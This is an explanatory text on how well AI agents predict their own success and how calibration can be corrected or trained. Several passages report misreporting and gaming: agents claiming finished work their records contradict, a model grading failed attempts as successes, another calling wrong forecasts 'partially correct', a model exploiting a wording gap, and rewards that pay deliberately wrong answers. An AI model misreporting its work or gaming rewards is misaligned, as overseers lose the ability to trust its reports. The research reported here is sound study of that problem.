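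An agent's estimates of its chances of success can be far too high and still help someone decide what to work on, if the more promising problems get higher estimates. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this on unsolved mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The same model family then worked on the conjectures until 1 September, and the researchers had its solutions checked in Lean, a proof checker.

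A model's estimates of its chance of solving each of 87 conjectures averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. These figures exclude 13 other conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and the model had answered two only by exploiting a condition missing from the wording.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
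|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, meaning that if you paired a solved conjecture with an unsolved one, the model had given the solved one a higher chance about 71% of the time. Among the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 75%, the model solved 24%, compared with 7% of the rest. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17, even though their stated chances were far too high.

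The model picked its own problems, but this doesn't explain its miscalibration. If it were calibrated, its 60% conjectures would succeed 60% of the time, however many less promising ones it had left out. Because of the selection, though, nobody knows how accurate its estimates below 50% would have been. The nine successes are also weaker evidence for the ranking than they seem, because some of the conjectures were related and were settled by the same argument.

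When the model gave itself a high chance of success, the problem often did have a feature it could exploit. Its typical mistake was to treat a plausible reduction as a proof. It reduced the one conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it then couldn't prove.

### When skill improves and self-knowledge may not

Terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure systems, fix code or manage services, are closer to the repair agent's work. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three open models to estimate their chance of success from the task description alone, and ran 32 attempts at each task. On a set of 100 tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38. On a harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks,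 but by less than their success rates fell.

GLM-5.2 may be better than the small models at predicting its own success. But it also succeeds more often, and an agent that predicts an 86% chance of success on every task becomes less overconfident just by getting better at the tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none, so GLM-5.2's forecast was more accurate only because it was better at the task.

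On another task, Qwen estimated its chance of success at 18% before starting, and it succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. As in the coding study, the earlier estimate was more accurate.

The comparison with a constant forecast makes it easier to separate skill from self-knowledge. The figures for the coding agents come from the reviewers looking for bugs, which had the best Brier scores in that study:

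| Agent | Tasks | Brier score | Constant forecast at the actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Coding | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Conjectures | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal, easier set | 0.21 | 0.20 or lower |

Even someone with only a rough idea of these success rates could have beaten most of the agents without reading a single task.

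### Search results and error messages

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one trained to use it. To isolate the effect on confidence, they looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong.

On one set of factual questions, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% without a search tool to 90% with the tool and instructions, and 95% with the tool and training. On a set of competition maths problems, a tool for running code had the opposite effect, with average confidence in wrong answers falling from 97% to 92% with instructions and 87% with training. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' feedback, since a search returns noisy material that can seem to support a wrong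 answer, whereas running code gives a definite result.

This is plausible, but search was always paired with factual questions and code with maths, so the subject could account for some of the difference. And 87% is still very high for answers that are all wrong. If the explanation is right, the company should be more wary when the repair agent's confidence rises after finding a wiki page that fits its diagnosis than when it rises after rerunning the failing login. Even clear feedback only helps if the agent takes it into account. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents to order, and found that the coding agents claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted the claim.

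Xuan and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by training. If the agent answers with confidence q, its reward is

- 1 + β<sub>1</sub>(1 − (1 − q)<sup>2</sup>) for a correct answer,
- −β<sub>2</sub>q<sup>2</sup> for a wrong one.

An earlier reward subtracted the Brier penalty from 1 for a correct answer and from 0 for a wrong one. Correct and wrong answers given with zero confidence therefore both earned 0, which gave the agent too little incentive to answer correctly. Under the new reward, a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.

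The two constants matter. An agent whose credence is c gets the best average reward by stating

q = β<sub>1</sub>c / (β<sub>1</sub>c + β<sub>2</sub>(1 − c)),

which equals c only when β<sub>1</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>. If β<sub>2</sub> were twice β<sub>1</sub>, an agent with a credence of 60% would do best by stating 43%.

The researchers trained three small models on search tasks with rewards of this kind. Calibration error fell by up to 68% and AUROC rose by up to 17%, while accuracy stayed competitive. The rise in AUROC is the more interesting result, because lowering every confidence estimate by the same amount wouldn't raise it. The method also worked with live web search and on maths tasks using code.

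### Confidence at the moment of acting

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested models on a form of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given a more than 50% chance of being royal, but only one of them was.

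Other models did better on much smaller samples. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Eight captures are too few to tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is overconfident, since its true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 79%. With four times as much text allowed per turn, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10.

Flash-Lite was too confident about where the royal piece was. Once that piece could have moved, even a program that tracked the game exactly couldn't reliably do better than giving every piece the same probability, so a calibrated player would have spread its probabilities widely. This overconfidence may not show in the final score. In one game, Flash-Lite put 70% on one square and 20% on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece happened to be the royal one.

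Joshi argues that the failure is specific to these moments of action, because high-confidence captures accounted for about 99% of the model's excess Brier penalty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because squared error penalizes a mistaken 80% 64 times as much as a mistaken 10%, so high-confidence mistakes will make up most of the penalty for almost any overconfident player. Flash-Lite may be badly calibrated in general, since it also came last of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on ordinary questions in July 2026.

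### Better records on questions

The best two models in that test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103. That is better than the roughly 0.18 and 0.14, respectively, that they would have scored by giving their overall accuracy as their forecast for every question. A human volunteer who answered the same 200 questions, with internet access and one minute for each, scored 0.105, though one person can't represent people in general.

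The questions covered physical puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On the last kind, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly, but were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds.

Some of the newest models are underconfident on a harder task. In *Frontier models need only one text* (December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked models to name the author of a piece of writing without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time, but its average confidence was 17.5%. When its stated confidence was 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 43% and an accuracy of only 5%.

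Models could also predict whether they would identify a text's writer before they tried. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the names of various writers and asked how well it knew them. It then identified the writer of 92% of the stories by writers it said it knew well, and of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it said it didn't know at all. No coding agent has predicted its own success nearly as well. This contrast fits the earlier evidence that models assess their own memory a little more accurately than their own reasoning.

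Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged a writer's age from a passage. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. For three models, sending the least confident answers to a human reviewer would have selected answers that needed review less than the rest.

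### Forecasts of world events

Unaided language models are modest forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models gave probabilities without access to news. On events after their training, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions whose answer was yes, scored 0.216. Newer versions were no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

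Web search helps models forecast almost as accurately as the betting market. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four agents on all 104 matches. The agents agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. The best agent scored 0.471 and the market scored 0.469 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for win, draw and loss. All four agents were underconfident about their top pick, partly because favourites did slightly better in this tournament than the odds implied.

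The agents differed more in how they judged their own mistakes. After each match, they learned the final score and assessed their forecasts. Gemini 3.1 Pro called its wrong picks incorrect 86% of the time. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, did so only 36% of the time and called most of its other wrong picks "partially correct".

Specialised systems now rival the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this use of a 2024 baseline. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters'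 predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

A contest with current human forecasts supports the same conclusion. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

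These are records of whole systems. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to other kinds of questions.

### Why good forecasters misjudge their own work

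An agent's own success is one of those other kinds, and it should be harder to predict for several reasons. One is that small errors about each step add up to a large error over a long task. Suppose a repair takes 20 independent steps, each with a 97% chance of going right, and the agent estimates each chance at 99%. It will expect to succeed 82% of the time but will actually succeed 54% of the time. An agent that looked almost perfectly calibrated on single steps would be overconfident by nearly 30 points on the whole repair.

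World events also have base rates that a model can learn from its training text or look up, but text written before a model existed can't contain that model's success rate on disk faults. Long tasks cause practical problems too, which a quick test on single questions can miss. Joshi found that Flash-Lite gave a properly formatted answer in 89% of isolated chess positions but only 61% of positions in real games.

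None of this explains why agents so often overestimate their chances of success. One common suggestion, which Joshi mentions as a possible cause but does not test, is that training on human approval rewards confident-sounding answers. This probably contributes, but a general push towards confidence should appear on every task, and models trained in broadly similar ways were underconfident about football matches and about who wrote a text.

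Models' favouritism towards their own work explains little of their overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's repairs, GPT gave its own an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of repairs.

The best-supported explanation for agents' overconfidence is that plausible-looking work persuades them it is correct. This would explain why reviewers did slightly worse after seeing the code, why ChatGPT mistook reductions for proofs, and why Qwen passed 31 of 32 attempts when only one had succeeded. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially worse calibrated on logic problems after solving them than before. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro gave itself an average 99%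 chance of success on its coding tasks before there was any code.

Gemini's 99% looks more like the result of missing information about its own success rate, and so does the small adjustment that all three terminal agents made for harder tasks. The company would need a different remedy for each problem. If finished work skews the repair agent's estimate, the engineer should record that estimate before the repair and have the reviewer look for faults. If the agent lacks information about how often it succeeds, the engineer can get the success rate from her log.

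## Correcting confidence with the track record

An engineer who finds that an agent is overconfident can leave the agent as it is and correct its figures from her log.

### Replacing the stated figure

In the log of 40 repairs, the agent succeeded 14 times out of 20 when it stated 90% confidence, and 8 times out of 20 when it stated 60%. The simplest correction, called histogram binning, replaces each stated confidence level with the observed success rate at that level. Here, 90% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 40%.

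The Brier score then falls from 0.265 to 0.225, which is better than the 0.2475 a forecaster would get by saying 55% every time. The correction removes all of the miscalibration but doesn't change how the repairs are ranked. AUROC therefore stays at about 0.65, and the engineer is no better than before at picking out the bad repairs.

The new score is slightly optimistic because the correction was tested on the same 40 repairs used to calculate it. If the true success rates are 70% and 40%, a correction based on 20 repairs at each confidence level would average about 0.236 on new repairs.

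Binning gives no answer for a figure that the agent has never used, such as 80%. Platt scaling does, because it fits a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to the results. If p is the stated confidence and p′ the corrected one, a common version is

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p)).

The parameter a moves all the figures up or down, and b sets how far apart they are. The best fit to the repair log has a = −0.69 and b = 0.70. It turns 90% into 70% and 60% into 40%, as before, and also turns 80% into 57% and 95% into 80%.

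Temperature scaling uses the Platt scaling formula without the term *a*. It can only move confidence figures towards or away from 50%, so it cannot turn 60% into 40%. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. This makes it more flexible than Platt scaling but also more sensitive to chance variation, as *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) notes. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling consistently did better than the other three methods.

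### When the correction stops working

A correction needs enough cases to be reliable. If the agent stated 90% confidence for 20 repairs and 14 succeeded, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 46% to 88%. The uncertainty is greater for confidence levels the agent rarely states. If it has stated 80% three times and succeeded each time, binning would turn 80% into 100%. A common safeguard is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating the rate, which gives 80% in that case and 68% for the repairs. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose Platt scaling partly because binning and isotonic regression tend to overfit the small test sets common in software engineering.

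New kinds of task can also break a correction. Suppose the company starts sending the agent harder faults, and its overall success rate falls from 55% to 30%. In the old log, 14 of the 22 successes and 6 of the 18 failures had a stated confidence of 90%. If those proportions still hold, the success rate at 90% is now

(0.30 × 14/22) / (0.30 × 14/22 + 0.70 × 6/18) = 45%.

The engineer would still be turning 90% into 70%, which is 25 points too high.

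A new model version may need a very different correction. Before starting their coding tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident by 35 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 77 points, so a correction fitted to GPT-5.2-Codex would have left Gemini 3 Pro more than 40 points too high. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined separate programs that predict whether an agent will succeed. Their calibration carried over to some new agent systems but not others, even within one benchmark. When the model changes, the engineer should start a new log and treat the old correction as a rough first guess.

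### Using the whole run

All these corrections start from a single number. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used the agent's whole run instead. At every step, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, and they summarised these probabilities in 48 features of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
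- how confident the model is at the first and last steps
- the overall shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length

A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because runs are expensive to collect. They had at most 500 runs per benchmark, and more complex models overfitted. One version uses all 48 features, and another drops those that contribute little. Features from the first and last steps were most often the best single predictors.

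The reduced version did better than stated confidence on each of these three sets of questions:

| Questions | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, whole run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE (expert problems) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

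AUROC hardly rose on HLE, although the improvement looks largest there. The method mainly learned that the agent usually fails on such problems. Temperature scaling of the last step's token probabilities still left a calibration error of 0.436 on HLE, probably because moving confidence towards 50% isn't enough when the agent nearly always fails.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A reduced version trained on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, which was lower than the 0.082 from training on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA its error was 0.304, three times that of direct training. A version trained on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro had an error of 0.504 on HLE, compared with 0.031 for direct training, but its AUROC was the same, so it ranked HLE runs as well as a version trained on them. Only the general level of its confidence was wrong, and an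 engineer could probably fix that with a few dozen results from the new task.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools. This version had a calibration error of 0.118, the lowest of any method they tried. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%, and training directly on GAIA gave better Brier and AUROC scores. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

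### Showing the agent its own record

The engineer could instead show the agent its past results and let it correct itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can do this.

Llama, GPT and Claude models were first asked how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Hidden reasoning was turned off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models.

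Next, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. Before each decision, it stated its chance of success. Its earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in its context, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Either all the models could solve a task or none could. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of these two types, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

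The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from failure and earned much more by the ninth contract. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, which is the right share. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Capability doesn't fully explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Much like the engineer's correction, experience made the models that learned from it more cautious but little better at telling which tasks they could solve. Every model still put its average chance of success above 50%, though it could solve only half the tasks. The test may also overstate what the models learned about themselves, because they all passed or failed the same tasks and a model could do well just by judging how hard a task was.

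Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions fitted their stated estimates. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. With $1 to gain or lose, a risk-neutral model should accept any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%, but all the models had higher thresholds. A model that accepts only above 70% is treating a lost dollar as about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as important as a gained one.

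The researchers concluded that the models were risk-averse and chose sensibly given their estimates, but that the estimates were too high. Another explanation that fits the data is that a model may learn to distrust its estimates without lowering them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned down many more contracts while its stated confidence fell only a little, so someone who looked only at its stated confidence would have missed most of what it had learned.

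In a third experiment, ten models worked on longer software tasks and gave a new confidence estimate after every tool call. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it. These are older models, and current ones may learn more from their records. Until someone shows that they do, the engineer's correction is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent learning.

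### Treating oneself as a thermometer

The engineer has an obvious reason to rely on the record. It is less clear that the agent should rely on it, because the agent has just examined the server and the record contains only old repairs. Philosophers have debated the same question about people.

In a much-discussed example from Adam Elga, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control warns her that the altitude may be impairing her reasoning, and that pilots in her situation get such calculations right only half the time. Many people think her confidence should fall to 50%, even if her calculation was correct.

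Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, calls the view behind this verdict "calibrationism". It holds that your credence should equal your expected reliability, worked out independently of the reasoning in question. Without the independence condition, the pilot could reply that she does have enough fuel, so this must be one of the times she got it right. The repair agent could dismiss any record of failures in the same way.

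White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether we should treat our own conclusions like the readings of an instrument. If a thermometer reads 53 degrees and you know only that it is right half the time, you should be 50% confident in the reading. White considers a similar rule for people, that your credence in a conclusion should equal how reliable you expected to be about it beforehand. By reliability he means a propensity to be right, which can differ from the actual record because even a good thermometer can be wrong several times in a row by chance. By this definition, an agent's record of 14 successes out of 20 is evidence of its reliability, which may be higher or lower than 70%.

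Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object that this rule ignores what the evidence supports. In their example, the anaesthetist Anton correctly works out from medical data that his patient needs dose B. A cook then tells him that the mushrooms he ate leave doctors only 60% reliable at this task. His colleague Anna, who misread the same data and chose dose A, is told that she ate them too. Under White's rule, 60% confidence in B is right for Anton and 60% confidence in A is right for Anna. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60% confident in B, because the data favour it.

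They also deny that Anton can ignore the warning. If he stayed confident in every dose he calculated, he could count them all as correct and conclude that the mushrooms hadn't affected him, without checking any patients. An agent that grades its own repairs can likewise conclude that it is reliable without checking whether the repairs worked.

Schoenfield argues that neither version of calibrationism works. One version bases your credence on the conclusion you reached, which makes rationality too easy. Someone with an excellent record at simple reasoning might see a coin land heads 100 times and conclude that tails is due, and her confidence would count as rational. The other version bases your credence on what the evidence really supports, but then the comparison with thermometers no longer supports the view. Nobody thinks that a thermometer that is right half the time should make you 50%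 confident in the actual temperature, whatever that is.

The second version can also lead to correcting for the same bias twice. Suppose you are 80% confident that your child will win a dance competition, then learn that you always overrate your children by 20 points. You could infer that the evidence supports 60%, then wrongly subtract another 20 points to reach 40%. This could easily happen with the repair agent too. If it has read its record and already lowered 90% to 70%, a program that applies the engineer's correction will lower the figure again. The engineer should log whether the agent had seen its record when it gave each figure, and fit a separate correction for each case.

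Schoenfield suggests solving this by treating calibrationism as a rule for what to do with a conclusion you have reached, not as an account of what the evidence supports. This suits the repair company, because its correction program has only the agent's stated confidence and track record, and so can only follow a rule of that kind. Someone else has to read the server's logs to find out whether they support the diagnosis.

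Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, raises a different objection, that the view commits the base-rate fallacy. A formula in Schoenfield's later paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* makes the problem clear. If your credence in a claim was c, and an instrument that is right with probability r (whether or not the claim is true) reports that it is true, your new credence should be

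c · r / (c · r + (1 − c)(1 − r)).

Suppose the agent's diagnoses are right 70% of the time, and it blames the disk for a crash. If disks cause only 10% of crashes, the chance that it is right is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or 21%. If the agent were right only half the time, no better than chance, its diagnosis should leave the engineer's estimate at 10%, not move it to 50%. The engineer can avoid the base-rate fallacy by looking up how often the agent was right when it blamed the disk, because that frequency already reflects how rare disk faults are.

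### Which repairs to compare with

She still has to choose which past repairs to count. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence in a disk repair on the billing server. Among the 20 earlier repairs at 90%, suppose 11 of the 12 disk repairs succeeded, as did 3 of the 8 network repairs. Two of the disk repairs were on the billing server.

| Past repairs at 90% | Successes | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
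| All repairs | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Disk faults | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Disk faults on the billing server | 1 of 2 | 50% |

This is the reference class problem. All three figures summarize the log accurately. A narrower class contains cases more like the new repair, but fewer of them, and the rule of matching your credence to your reliability doesn't determine which class to use.

Statisticians often compromise by blending the rate for each narrow class with the rate for the wider class that contains it. If the engineer gives the wider class the weight of ten extra repairs, the figure for disk faults becomes (11 + 7)/(12 + 10), or 82%. Doing the same for the billing server, with 82% as the wider rate, gives 77%. The weight of ten is a judgment call, but she can test it by checking which weight would have best predicted the outcomes of earlier repairs.

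Earlier research had found that a single Platt correction didn't work well for program repair. Lin, Liu and colleagues instead grouped similar pieces of real code automatically and fitted a separate correction to each group. Across 14 models, this clearly improved calibration for changes requested by code reviewers, and less clearly for repairing bugs and security flaws.

They also got better results when they started from a different figure, the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its change. Most tokens in a repair are routine, so an average hides the risky ones. If a model gives 199 tokens a probability of 99% and one crucial token 30%, the average is still almost 99%.

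### Acting or asking for help

Suppose a successful repair is worth 10 to the company, a failed one costs 30, and asking a person for help is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of going ahead is

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.

The expected gain is positive only when p is above 0.75. At the stated 90%, each repair has an expected gain of 6, so the agent would go ahead. At the corrected 70%, each repair loses 2 on average, so the agent should ask for help. Over the 20 repairs the agent rated at 90%, the company would have expected to gain 120 but would have lost 40.

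The expected value depends only on the engineer's best estimate of p, so an estimate of 70% is reason enough to ask, even though the interval around it includes the 75% threshold. If she uses Platt scaling, the agent would have to state at least 93% confidence before its corrected figure passed the threshold.

The choice of reference class can reverse the decision. At 70%, the agent should ask for help with the billing server's disk, but the blended 77% narrowly favors going ahead. In the 20 past repairs, fixing disk faults gained 80 in total and fixing network faults lost 120, so treating them alike would lead to large losses.

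The threshold also depends on what happens when the agent asks. If a person can usually fix the fault, and asking is worth 5 after paying for her time, the agent should go ahead only above 87.5%. If nobody is available until morning, and waiting is worth −4 because of the outage, the threshold falls to 65% and the agent should attempt the repair at 70%.

Once the agent asks for help with every doubtful repair, the log gets no new results for those repairs, and the engineer can't tell whether the agent has improved. The models in the contract experiment had the same problem, since they got no feedback on whether they could have done the work they declined. The engineer can keep the correction up to date by having the agent attempt a random sample of these repairs on test servers, where a failure does little harm.

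## Training an agent to state calibrated confidence

Using a log to correct an agent's stated confidence leaves the agent itself as overconfident as before. Developers who can change the model's weights can instead train it to state better-calibrated confidence. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. The result depends heavily on how the program computes the score.

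### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

Tests usually give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model never gains by abstaining under this rule, because even a wild guess is sometimes right. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date would be right about once in 365 times, so guessing would still score higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. On those tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

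Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only when p is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

A reward for correctness alone also ignores any confidence the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained this way on factual questions. It got 63% of them right, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have had the same scores.

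### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

Damani and colleagues then subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If Y is the outcome and q the stated confidence, the new reward is

R = Y − (q − Y)<sup>2</sup>.

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)<sup>2</sup>, and a wrong one earns −q<sup>2</sup>. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)q<sup>2</sup>] = p<sup>2</sup> − (q − p)<sup>2</sup>.

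The best report is therefore q = p, which gives an average reward of p<sup>2</sup>. Since p<sup>2</sup> rises with p, being right more often also always increases the average reward. Suppose the repair agent can choose between a repair with a 60% chance of success and one with an 80% chance. With honest forecasts, the average rewards are 0.36 and 0.64. Claiming 90% for the first repair would lower its average reward to 0.27.

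The factual questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also trained the model on maths problems. In this table, each cell gives the result of the correctness reward and then that of the calibration reward:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
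|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

AUROC rose, so the model did more than lower all its confidence scores. Outside the training domain, though, its confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them added up to about 1 on HotpotQA and to more than 1 on unfamiliar questions.

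The training prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration seems to have come from the reward. The same instruction lowered the calibration error of the model trained for correctness only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of only 0.09 even without the analysis.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the maths training with other models. On Qwen3-8B, the calibration reward halved the calibration error, from 0.32 to 0.16, and accuracy hardly changed. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibration reward gave 52.1% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the correctness reward, and only a slightly lower calibration error (0.29 against 0.35). The derivation shows that the best possible behaviour loses no accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find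 it. Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the answer and the confidence separately, and reports better calibration with competitive or improved accuracy.

Developers can also use the gap between confidence and outcome to decide which attempts to emphasize most in training. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) treats overconfident failures as the most serious kind of attempt. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives extra weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes when training the model's answers.

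### Rewards that pay for failure

Replacing the Brier penalty with another proper scoring rule can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. With a log penalty, an answer that is right half the time earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, even when the model correctly states 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more, at 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this flaw. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the scheme is proper, an honest model that is right with probability p receives an average reward of p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p), which has slope f(p) − g(p). Being right more often therefore increases the average reward as long as the reward for a right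 answer is never lower than the reward for a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, developers only need to check that f(0) is at least g(0).

Damani and colleagues' reward only just avoids favoring wrong answers, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the model states zero confidence. If developers double the Brier penalty, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. A model that reports its confidence honestly then does better by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. If developers use the log penalty instead, that threshold is about 65%.

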